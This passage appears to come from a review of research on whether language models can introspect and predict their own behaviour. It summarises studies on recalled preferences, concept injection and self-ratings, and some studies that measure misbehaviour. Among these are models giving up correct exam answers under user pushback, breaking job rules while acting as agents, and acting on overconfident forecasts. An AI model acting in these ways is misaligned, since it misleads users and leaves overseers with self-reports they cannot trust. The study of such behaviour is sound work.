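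Some evidence is positive. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weightings of several attributes, without telling them the weightings. When asked in a fresh conversation, the models gave weightings that correlated with the ones they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want doesn't explain the result. The training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences themselves, in which case the model was recalling that fact rather than observing its own decision, though either would be enough to predict its next choice.

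Lindsey tested more directly whether a model is aware of its internal states. He added the pattern of activity for some concept to a model while it was running and asked it whether it noticed anything. When he added the pattern for text in capital letters, the model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". It detected such changes only some of the time.

Tools that translate networks' internal activity into English provide another sign that networks hold information about themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to describe a pattern of activity in words and the other to rebuild the pattern from the description. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, interpreters of this general type usually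 work better if they start from the model under study than from a different one. It concludes overall that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is introspecting, because the model could give the same correct answer through self-access or a good guess. It proposes looking inside the network for evidence that the same process produces both the behaviour and the model's report of it.

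### Asking a model how it would behave

People who ask an AI about itself may want to know whether it would lie under pressure or break its instructions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of this kind.

One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each exam subject. The models predicted their own rates, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated how closely the predictions tracked the real differences between subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0 per cent for every subject, so its predictions gave no information about how the subjects differed.

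Averaged over all the models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same, with the model's record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model's statement about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its statement about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | +0.28 |
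| Other models' statements about themselves, after seeing the same questions | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

The models could predict some of how AI systems behave in general, but little of how they differ from one another. The best predictor in the table does not query the model being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar detected no advantage for large, recent models over small ones in describing themselves.

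An average over nine evaluations could hide real self-knowledge, because the models hardly differ on some of them. For example, they mostly find the same exam subjects hard. In the two evaluations of whether a model breaks the rules of a job while working as an agent, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model. On these two, asking models about themselves worked better than asking about AI in general, with correlations of +0.11 against −0.09 and +0.22 against +0.02. But other models' statements about themselves worked about as well, at +0.24 and +0.21. The tasks were also long and the models saw only the opening, so they may have had difficulty predicting how the tasks would unfold.

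The one clear effect of mentioning the model itself was on harmful behaviour, where the models' predictions were 15 percentage points lower than when the question was about AI agents in general.

Given a model's record, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model better than the model predicted itself with the same record (+0.28 against +0.19).

Self-simulation, if it happens, would be of little use here, because a model would have to simulate 100 conversations before answering to find out how often it would give in on 100 questions. It can quickly apply a general theory of AI assistants instead, and its answers look as if it does.

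Predicting its own reasoning seems no easier for a model. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) had models name in advance the considerations their forecasts of events would depend on. In its first experiment, every combination of models scored 8 to 28 percentage points below its baseline. The models were at most slightly better at naming these considerations for their own forecasts than for another model's, so the failure isn't specific to self-prediction.

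### Forecasts of success

A model can also predict whether it will succeed at a task. This is only partly a prediction about itself, because success also depends on the task, and a model that can predict its exact answer may still be unable to predict whether that answer is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, but the Claude models were an exception. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

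The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. Suppose a job pays $100 for success and loses $150 for failure. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80 per cent accepts the job, because by that estimate it would gain $50 on average. If its real chance is 50 per cent, it loses $25 on average. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures, and then made better decisions.

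How well a model's self-ratings predict its success depends on what it is asked to rate and whether it sees the actual question. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-rating by 12 models on 38 tasks. Ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than ratings of confidence did, especially on harder tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its skill was comparatively unreliable when based on a general description of the task.

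None of these three studies establishes privileged access. Any capable reader can tell that a hard question is hard, and the five-by-five grid of models suggests that this accounts for most of models' ability to predict their own success.

### Descriptions that change what they describe

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, asked whether a language model can write out its preferences as a quine writes out its own text. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves. Other models then read a description and answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one in a headline. If the description captured the preferences of the model that wrote it, the readers' choices should have moved towards that model's choices.

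The researchers scored the match from 0 to 1. A model matched a fresh run of itself at 0.979, and unrelated models matched each other at about 0.89. On average, reading the description didn't improve a model's match with the description's author, and sometimes it lowered the match. For example, glm-4.5-air matched deepseek-v3 at 0.886 before reading deepseek-v3's description and at 0.831 afterwards. Longer descriptions, of up to 2,000 words, didn't help.

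When Babu and colleagues gave the readers a list of the author's actual answers, the match rose to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the lower match wasn't due to the readers. The researchers also gave some models a short written policy to follow and had them describe themselves while following it. These descriptions conveyed the preferences to other models almost as well as the policy did. A model can evidently describe preferences it has been given in writing, but it has more difficulty describing the ones it acquired in training in a way that another model can use. This doesn't prove that the descriptions were false.

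In another test, each model read the description it had written before answering, which made the description something like a revealed prediction. The models' match with their earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated prose of the same length had nearly as large an effect, so most of the shift may come from any long text in the prompt. Still, a description that was accurate when the model wrote it could be slightly wrong once the model had read it.

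Blandfort and Pawar ran into the same difficulty when they trained a model on records of its own behaviour. The model got better at predicting its behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so what the model had learned was partly about how it behaved before training.
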